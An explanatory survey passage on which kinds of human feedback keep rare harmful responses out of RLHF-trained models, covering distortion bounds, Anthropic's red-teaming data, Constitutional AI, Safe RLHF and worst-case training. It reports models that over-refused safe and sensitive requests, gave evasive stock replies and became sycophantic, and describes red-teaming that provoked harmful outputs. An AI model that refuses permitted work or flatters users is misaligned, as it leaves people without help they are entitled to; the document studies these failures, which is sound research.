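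### How far below the best average?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much average utility pairwise training can lose. It assumes that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user's choices follow their own Bradley-Terry model. In this model, γ multiplies the difference in utility, so a higher γ means more reliable choices. The paper defines distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the trained model's average utility, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average utility they could have had.

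Utility is lost because strong preferences get too little weight. With γ = 5, a user who gains 1 from a response prefers it 99% of the time, and a user who gains 0.2 prefers it 73% of the time. The first user gains five times as much, but their preference rate is only about twice as far from 50%. Suppose 30% of users gain 1 from X over Y, and 70% gain 0.2 from Y over X. X is better on average by 0.16, yet Y wins 51% of comparisons. *The Sign Estimator* describes the same bias and proposes a different way of combining the labels.

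If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(γ/2) · (1 + e^(−γ)) / (1 − e^(−γ))

For γ = 5 this is about 2.5, so the guarantee can't exceed 39% of the best average. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It looks for a model that no other model can beat more than half the time when their responses are compared, rather than giving each response a score. For the wedding jokes, that model would always choose B, which beats every other joke in a majority vote. If majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, the model chooses among the three at random.

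When γ is large, standard RLHF and DPO have a worst-case distortion of at least about γ, twice that of Nash learning. If training limits the KL divergence from the reference model, as it usually does, the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with γ, while the bound for Nash learning stays the same. The limit makes what the model writes depend on the sizes of the gaps between scores, rather than only on which response scores highest.

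These are worst cases, and ordinary populations may lose much less. They also concern the average, which can be high while a small group does badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to every group on a list that the developer draws up in advance, even if the groups overlap. The model gives different responses to members of different groups. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group lost about 22% of the achievable utility with Nash learning (a distortion of 1.28) and about 7% with the new method (a distortion of 1.08).

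### Harm to a few people

Suppose 100 judges compare four plans for losing weight quickly. One is a three-day fast, which 98 judges like best. The other two judges take insulin, so the fast could put them in hospital, and they rank it last. The 98 split about evenly over which of the three ordinary plans is worst, so about 33 judges flag each one.

The fast generally wins whichever rule is used, with 98 best picks, only two worst flags and 294 of a possible 300 Borda points. It also wins on thumbs up, with 98, unless almost everyone approves of an ordinary plan too. A rule based on worst flags would select a plan that nobody ranked last, if the batch contained one, but two flags in 100 are easy to mistake for careless clicks. In most datasets, the problem wouldn't appear in the labels. If one randomly chosen judge sees the batch, there is a 98% chance that the judge isn't one of the two at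 risk. With three judges, the chance that neither of the two is included is still 94%.

Knowing everyone's exact utility might not change the result either. If the fast is worth one point more than the other plans to each of the 98, it has the higher average unless it is worth over 49 points less to each of the other two. A five-point rating scale can't record a difference that large. If the 98 rate the fast 5, the two rate it 1 and everyone rates the ordinary plans 4, the fast wins with an average of 4.92 to 4.

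Recording severity therefore helps only if the developer stops averaging it with everything else. The developer could, for example, reject any response that credible judges rate as severely harmful. It also helps to ask judges about harm to other people. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a dataset of judgments about AI-generated images, has separate ratings for harm to the judge and harm that others might perceive. If asked about others, a judge who doesn't take insulin could still report that the fast is dangerous for people who do. Developers would need to check how judges use the scale, since some may use only its ends, as *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) points out.

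Another option is to combine the ratings differently. Halpern and colleagues discuss Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. It ranks a response worth 2 to everyone above one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. But the fast would still win, because two low ratings out of 100 barely affect the product. Judging each plan by its lowest rating would reject the fast, but it would also let one careless or dishonest judge block any response. A compromise is to average only the lowest 5% of ratings, which gives the fast 3.4 and the ordinary plans 4.

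Any rule that gives more weight to objectors also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which two judges rate a response 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. By reporting 0, the third judge lowers the average from 5 to 4. The median stays at 6 whatever that judge reports. This makes it resistant to manipulation, but it also means that low ratings from the two people whom the fast endangers would not affect it.

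Brodkey and colleagues' method could protect those two without taking the fast away from everyone else, but only if the developer had listed people who take insulin as a group and the model knew that a user belonged to it. The error in the guarantee also depends on how many comparisons come from the group, so a group that makes up 2% of users needs about 50 times as many comparisons in total as the whole population does for the same accuracy.

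## Which kind of feedback keeps rare harmful responses out?

Suppose a model gives a harmful response one time in a thousand, and a developer collects labels on 60,000 batches of four responses. About 240 of the 240,000 responses will be harmful, almost always one to a batch, so about 99.6% of batches will contain none. Because the judge must flag the worst response in every batch, even a judge who makes no mistakes will put about 99.6% of the flags on acceptable responses.

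The table shows where the 240 harmful responses end up under each kind of label, and what share of that group they make up.

| Label | Group with the harmful responses | Size of the group | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst flag | Flagged as worst | 60,000 | 0.4% |
| Best pick | Not picked as best | 180,000 | 0.13% |
| Safe or unsafe, perfect judge | Marked unsafe | 240 | 100% |
| Safe or unsafe, 1% false alarms | Marked unsafe | about 2,640 | 9% |

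Harmful responses are four times as common among the flagged responses as in the whole dataset, but only a third more common among the responses that lost when judges picked the best. Judging safety separately isolates them. But because harmful responses are so rare, a judge who wrongly marks 1% of acceptable responses as harmful produces ten false alarms for every real case.

A reward model can do somewhat better than these shares suggest, because it learns how often judges flag each kind of response. But relative labels don't record severity, so training does little to make it score lethal advice far below clumsy writing. As the output shares under ideal selection showed, copying best picks keeps nearly all harmful responses out of the training data if each batch contains an acceptable response.

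When harm is concentrated on a few prompts, all four responses in a batch may be harmful. Picking the best then rewards a harmful response, and rejecthe worst leaves three harmful responses unpenalized. If nine in ten responses to a prompt are harmful, all four will be harmful in 66% of batches. Developers who search for rare harm end up with many prompts like this.

### Anthropic's two questions

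The best-documented case of such a search comes from Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company hired crowdworkers to chat with a 52-billion-parameter model. At each turn, a worker saw two responses and clicked one, and the conversation continued from the chosen response. In ordinary chats, workers clicked the more helpful and honest response. In red-teaming chats, they tried to provoke the model into using toxic language or helping with something like a bank robbery, and clicked the more harmful response.

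The base dataset has 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. Anthropic did not define harm and relied on the workers' intuitions. Its researchers later agreed with the workers on only about 63% of a sample of comparisons.

Training treated the less harmful response in each red-teaming pair as the chosen one. Models trained on both helpfulness and red-teaming data were much harder to provoke into harmful responses than models trained on helpfulness data alone, so the labels did reduce harm. But many of the early models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy and professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

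Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained their model too hard on harmlessness and not hard enough on helpfulness. A response like "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good score on a red-teaming prompt. The model only has to recognise a harmful request to respond this way, which is easier than learning to be helpful. During training, its harmlessness scores rose into the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, where the reward model had few training examples. Its helpfulness scores stayed within the usual range.

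A better response would explain why the request is harmful and perhaps try to talk the user out of it. Bai and colleagues call a model that does this a "hostage negotiator", but their models did not learn to do it. They attribute this to the red-teaming question. Workers always continued with the more harmful response, so the data beyond the first turn contained no examples of a sophisticated response to a harmful request, and the model learned only what to avoid.

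They partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. For future datasets, they planned to have workers choose the best response and recommended that other developers do the same. In early trials, however, some workers got confused when they had to pick the least harmful response while trying to provoke harmful ones, and this often led to errors in the data.

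### The same label, a different conversation

With only two responses, clicking the more harmful one produces the same training pair as clicking the less harmful one. If the workers made no errors, changing which one they were asked to click would not have changed what any single comparison taught, but it would have changed the next turn, because a model that has just given a harmful response is likely to give another.

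In an invented example, 30% of first-turn responses are harmful. In the second turn, 80% are harmful if the first response was harmful and 30% if it was not.

| | Continue with the more harmful response | Continue with the less harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| Second turn follows a harmful response | 51% | 9% |
| Both second-turn responses harmful | 37% | 14% |
| Neither second-turn response harmful | 26% | 45% |

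In the first column, 37% of second-turn pairs train the model to prefer one harmful response to another, and only 26% compare two acceptable responses. A model can learn to decline well only from pairs that include a good refusal, and to learn which of two good refusals is better, it needs pairs in which both responses are acceptable. The difference grows with each turn, and a typical conversation in Anthropic's data had about four comparisons.

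The choice of model probably contributed too. Anthropic collected 42,000 of its 44,000 red-teaming comparisons with its initial model, before any training on feedback. It collected most of its helpfulness comparisons later, with better models or with responses a reward model had already selected. Even if workers had always continued with the less harmful response, they would rarely have seen a skilful refusal, because the initial model didn't often write one.

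Anthropic followed the harmful conversations to find out how far users could push the model. Attackers will push a deployed model in the same way, and a dataset that always continues from the better response contains few examples of a model that has already gone wrong and needs to recover. A developer could ask the worker to judge each pair and then continue the conversation with one of the two responses at random, so that the worker's judgment doesn't determine which one is used.

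### Chosen responses that were still harmful

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read 4,200 of the 42,000 chosen responses in the red-teaming data and sorted them into three groups. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and workers had preferred them only because the alternative was worse.

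Chehbouni and colleagues call this an illusion of choice. A developer who assumes the chosen response is harmless will be wrong almost half the time. The red-teaming prompts ranged from violent crime to what someone might spell with alphabet soup, and the labels weighted them all equally.

To see what models learn from the data, they trained three older models that had not had extensive safety training. They trained one version of each on the helpfulness data alone and another on the full dataset. They tested the models on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe prompts that can look unsafe. The table shows each model's refusal rate in percent.

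| Model | Unsafe prompts: helpfulness data | Unsafe prompts: full data | Safe prompts: helpfulness data | Safe prompts: full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1 | 61.2 | 0.1 | 33.7 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.4 | 44.2 | 0.1 | 16.0 |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.0 | 62.5 | 0.1 | 26.0 |

All three models learned to refuse from the red-teaming data, but they still failed to refuse between 37% and 56% of unsafe prompts and refused many safe ones. The test counted phrases such as "I'm sorry" as refusals, so some of the refusals were probably failures to understand. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's responses after training on the full data, compared with 0.1% after training on helpfulness alone. We would expect this from a model trained on thousands of chosen responses in which another model was confused.

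Refusal rates also varied with the group a prompt mentioned. GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those that mentioned young people. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the red-teaming prompts, while "young" and "old" appeared more often in the helpfulness prompts. When Chehbouni and colleagues removed every prompt with an identity term, refusals of safe prompts fell for two of the three models, but refusals of unsafe prompts fell too.

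Before applying DPO, Chehbouni and colleagues trained each model to imitate the chosen responses. This common first step made the harmful chosen responses more damaging than they needed to be. DPO can learn from a pair of responses even when both are harmful, but imitation treats the chosen response as a good example, and in this dataset it was often harmful.

### Did the judges reward evasion?

Anthropic's next paper on the subject, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), instead attributes the refusals mainly to workers preferring evasive responses when a request was harmful. It mentions the practice of clicking the more harmful response only in a footnote, as a possible further cause.

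If the workers' preferences were the main cause, asking for the best response would not have helped much unless the instructions also defined "best". When Anthropic tested its models again, it changed the instructions, telling workers to choose the more thoughtful and transparent of two responses if both were similarly harmless. Under these instructions, the model trained on both halves of the old data lost much of its harmlessness lead over the model trained on helpfulness alone. Its harmlessness rating declined late in training, probably because it was becoming more evasive. Anthropic had also switched to a different company's workers, so the instructions may not explain the whole change. The result shows that the old data produced evasive models, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

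The new method replaced human labels for harm with written principles. A model wrote a response to a red-teaming prompt, criticised it using one of 16 principles and revised it, up to four times. Another model learned to imitate the revisions. An AI judge then used one of the principles to pick the less harmful response from each pair that this second model wrote, and those choices trained a reward model. The final model was almost never evasive and usually explained its objections.

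This success fits both explanations, because Anthropic changed the judge, the instructions and the responses at once. The revisions may have mattered most, since they gave the judge thoughtful refusals to choose from. Even though the judge was asked for the better response, with too much training the model still attached stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its responses to red-teaming prompts.

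### A separate label for harm

A judge who answers a single question about two responses has to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, and nobody can tell from the label how much each one counted. The two goals often conflict. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at predicting the other.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*, collected separate labels. Judges first marked each response as safe or unsafe, and a response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, by helpfulness and by harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The other labels trained a cost model, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. For each pair, its loss is:

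loss = −log σ( C(worse) − C(better) ) − log σ( s₁·C(worse) ) − log σ( s₂·C(better) )

C is the cost, and "worse" means more harmful. Each sign, s₁ or s₂, is +1 if the judge marked the corresponding response unsafe and −1 if safe. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two terms work like thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels, with the threshold between safe and unsafe fixed at a cost of zero.

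Suppose both responses in a pair are harmful. If the cost model gives them costs of 3 and 1, the total loss is 0.49. If it gives them −1 and −3, the total loss is 4.49, because negative costs wrongly mark both responses as safe. The first term of the loss is the same in both cases, since it depends only on the gap between the costs. A best pick or worst flag provides only that term, so it can't correct the wrong signs.

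Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B and repeated the whole process three times. Their counts show how often a relative label would have misled them.

| Round | Both responses safe | One safe, one unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.9% | 15.4% | 43.7% |
| 2 | 61.5% | 17.7% | 20.8% |
| 3 | 83.0% | 11.1% | 5.9% |

In the first round, the better response was unsafe in 43.7% of pairs. By the third round, the worse response was safe in 83.0% of pairs. In every round, fewer than a fifth of comparisons separated a safe response from an unsafe one. As a model improves, the main risk therefore shifts from endorsing harmful responses to penalising acceptable ones. The developers changed the mix of prompts between rounds and added red-teaming from the second round on, so the figures don't reflect the model's improvement alone.

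In reinforcement learning, the model is trained to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. To apply the limit, training subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. The weight λ rises while the average cost is too high and falls once the model meets the limit. This addresses the problem Anthropic had with excessive refusals, because the pressure to be safer eases once the model is safe enough. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights. Very high and very low weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and moderate weights still did worse than the adjustable one.

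Over the three rounds, the share of responses that human judges considered harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on a set of test prompts that included many designed to provoke harm. People also rated the final model more helpful than the original.

Dai and colleagues came closest to testing the labels themselves when they had judges relabel the first round's responses with one overall preference. Judges agreed with one another 61.65% of the time, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. A model trained on the overall preferences became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than that of the model trained on separate labels. Using only a safe-or-unsafe classifier as the cost also improved harmlessness much less than the full cost model did. It makes sense that combining safety labels with rankings worked best, because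 the labels show whether each response is safe and the rankings show how far apart responses are.

The usefulness of a safety label depends on its definition. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users are absolute labels too, and they probably helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. A list of 14 categories is closer to the prohibitions Cheng recommends, but its boundaries are just as vague.

### When no response is good enough

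If a developer has absolute scores, the simplest precaution is to discard any batch whose best response scores below a minimum. In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) describe using such a minimum for the Japanese model of the same name, pairing the best of four responses with the worst. An AI judge scored responses to safety prompts from 1 to 5, and the developers kept a pair only if the best response scored above 3 and the worst scored at least one point lower. For other prompts, the best response had to score above 6 out of 10 and the worst at least two points lower.

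The floor prevents the model from learning to prefer one harmful response to another. The minimum gap removes some of the batches in which there would be no real basis for flagging one response as the worst. But the rejected response's score has no upper limit, so a pair with scores of 5 and 4 qualifies, and training then makes a response that the judge considered safe less likely. Training on pairs like this in which both responses were refusals made Razin and colleagues' model comply with more unsafe requests.

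After filtering, only 1,193 of the 154,561 pairs for the smaller model were safety pairs. On a test of cautious behaviour in Japanese, the two models scored 3.69 and 3.70 out of 5, slightly above an open OpenAI model of similar size (3.55) and below GPT-5.4 (4.43). Liu and colleagues didn't train a version without the floor, so the floor's effect is unknown.

As a side effect, a floor discards the prompts for which the model has no good response. These are often the prompts on which it most needs training, so someone has to supply better responses to them.

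*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes a project to align an Arabic and English model with Islamic ethical and legal traditions. Over about a year, seven scholars put questions to three models at a time and marked each response as great, acceptable or unacceptable. If at least one response was unacceptable, they kept the question and wrote a good response, edited a model's response, or occasionally used a model's response unchanged. They then paired good responses with unacceptable ones. In 91.0% of the 5,386 pairs, a scholar had written or edited the good response.

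The researchers trained three versions of a small model to see which part of the data mattered. For one version, they added 2,782 of the good responses as examples to imitate, alongside about 2.94 million others. Three senior scholars, who did not know which model had written which response, preferred this version in 51.3% of judgments and the baseline in 14.4%. When the researchers also added the preference pairs, the scholars preferred the resulting model in 28.0% of judgments and the version without the pairs in 20.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.166).

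So a good response to copy was worth far more than a label marking it as better than a bad one. This is partly because the pairs mostly reused expert responses that the model had already learned from. The evidence is also limited, because the scholars who judged the models had helped to define the standard and had led the teams that wrote the data, and they often disagreed with one another about individual questions. The project was also about conformity to a tradition rather than rare dangers. Still, it suggests that Anthropic could have taught its model to negotiate by having people write a few thousand good refusals. *Constitutional AI* does the same job more cheaply by having the model revise its own responses.

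### Training on the worst cases

Even with good labels, a model can produce rare harmful responses if training limits only the average cost. Dai and colleagues first wrote their limit as a condition on every response, then applied it to the average cost because the stricter version was too hard to enforce. Suppose ordinary responses have a cost of −2 and harmful ones a cost of 20. The average stays at or below a limit of zero as long as no more than 9% of responses are harmful. A lower limit would reduce that share, but enough safe responses could always offset a severe harm.

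Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, therefore sort the costs of the trained model's responses and those of the reference model's, then compare the two sets across their whole range, quantile by quantile. Training must reduce the costs by a set total amount, and the developer can give extra weight to reductions among the most harmful responses. The researchers report that their models were about as helpful as ones trained with Safe RLHF and less harmful, including on a separate set of harmful requests.

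The weights matter because the constraint adds up only the quantiles where the trained model is better. With equal weights, a model could satisfy it by making ordinary responses a little safer, even if its worst 1% became more dangerous.

Other researchers optimise the worst cases directly. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) explains the usual measure, conditional value-at-risk, which is the average reward over the worst fraction α of responses. If one response in a thousand is harmful and α is 1%, harmful responses make up a tenth of the responses averaged instead of a thousandth, so training gives them 100 times the weight. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a method based on this idea avoided harmful output better than standard RLHF. Bai and colleagues had earlier used the reward model's score directly as the reward, but they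 said there was no good reason to do so and thought that penalising bad behaviour more strongly might improve the worst responses.

Extra weight doesn't help if the harmful response never appears in training. Reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a harmful response only when the model writes one, which happens less often as the model improves. If a harmful response has a probability of one in a million and each update uses 64 responses, it will appear about once every 15,600 updates.

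Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, solve this by training a second model to find the bad responses. The second model aims to write each response with a probability proportional to:

(probability under the main model) × exp(−c × reward)

The constant c determines how strongly the second model favours low rewards. If a harmful response has a probability of one in a thousand and a reward 10 points below that of every other response, then with c = 1 it would make up about 96% of what the second model writes. The main model keeps learning from its own responses as usual, and an additional term in the loss lowers the probability of the responses the second model writes.

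The first test used a task small enough to calculate the exact probability of harm. A small model completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and any completion containing a word from a list of mostly swear words counted as bad. Standard reinforcement learning quickly reduced the probability of bad completions, then made little further progress. With the second model, the probability kept falling to a much lower level, and the average reward was almost the same. Every method used the same number of samples, so the new one had only half as many updates.

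A two-token task is much simpler than a chatbot's, but the cause of the slowdown is general and applies to human labels too. A judge who sees only ordinary responses rarely sees a harmful one, whether the developer asks for the best response or the worst. A second model of this kind could fill the judge's batches with likely failures, provided that an earlier reward model recognises them. The responses the judge flags as worst would then often be harmful, and a safety verdict would catch the batches in which every response is harmful.

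### The missing comparison

Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle which kind of feedback best prevents rare harm. Researchers would need to collect best picks, worst flags, rankings and safety verdicts on the same batches of responses, train otherwise identical models on each, and count the harmful responses afterwards. Zhao and colleagues, Chittepu and colleagues and the studies of conditional value-at-risk compare training objectives but keep the kind of feedback fixed. Dai and colleagues compare one overall preference with separate labels, but they measured the difference by how often a model beat Alpaca, not how often it gave harmful responses.

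Common tests are far too small to measure rare harmful responses. A model that gives a harmful response one time in a thousand would probably give one or none on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2, even if those questions were as likely to elicit harmful responses as the ones in ordinary use. Researchers would need about 47,000 responses from each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that model from one that gives harmful responses half as often. To show with 95% confidence that a model's rate is below one in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 responses with no harmful ones.

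Prompts that provoke harm more often would let the researchers sample fewer responses. But a model could do well on these prompts by refusing everything, as Anthropic's early models nearly did with sensitive questions, so the researchers would also have to count refusals of safe requests.
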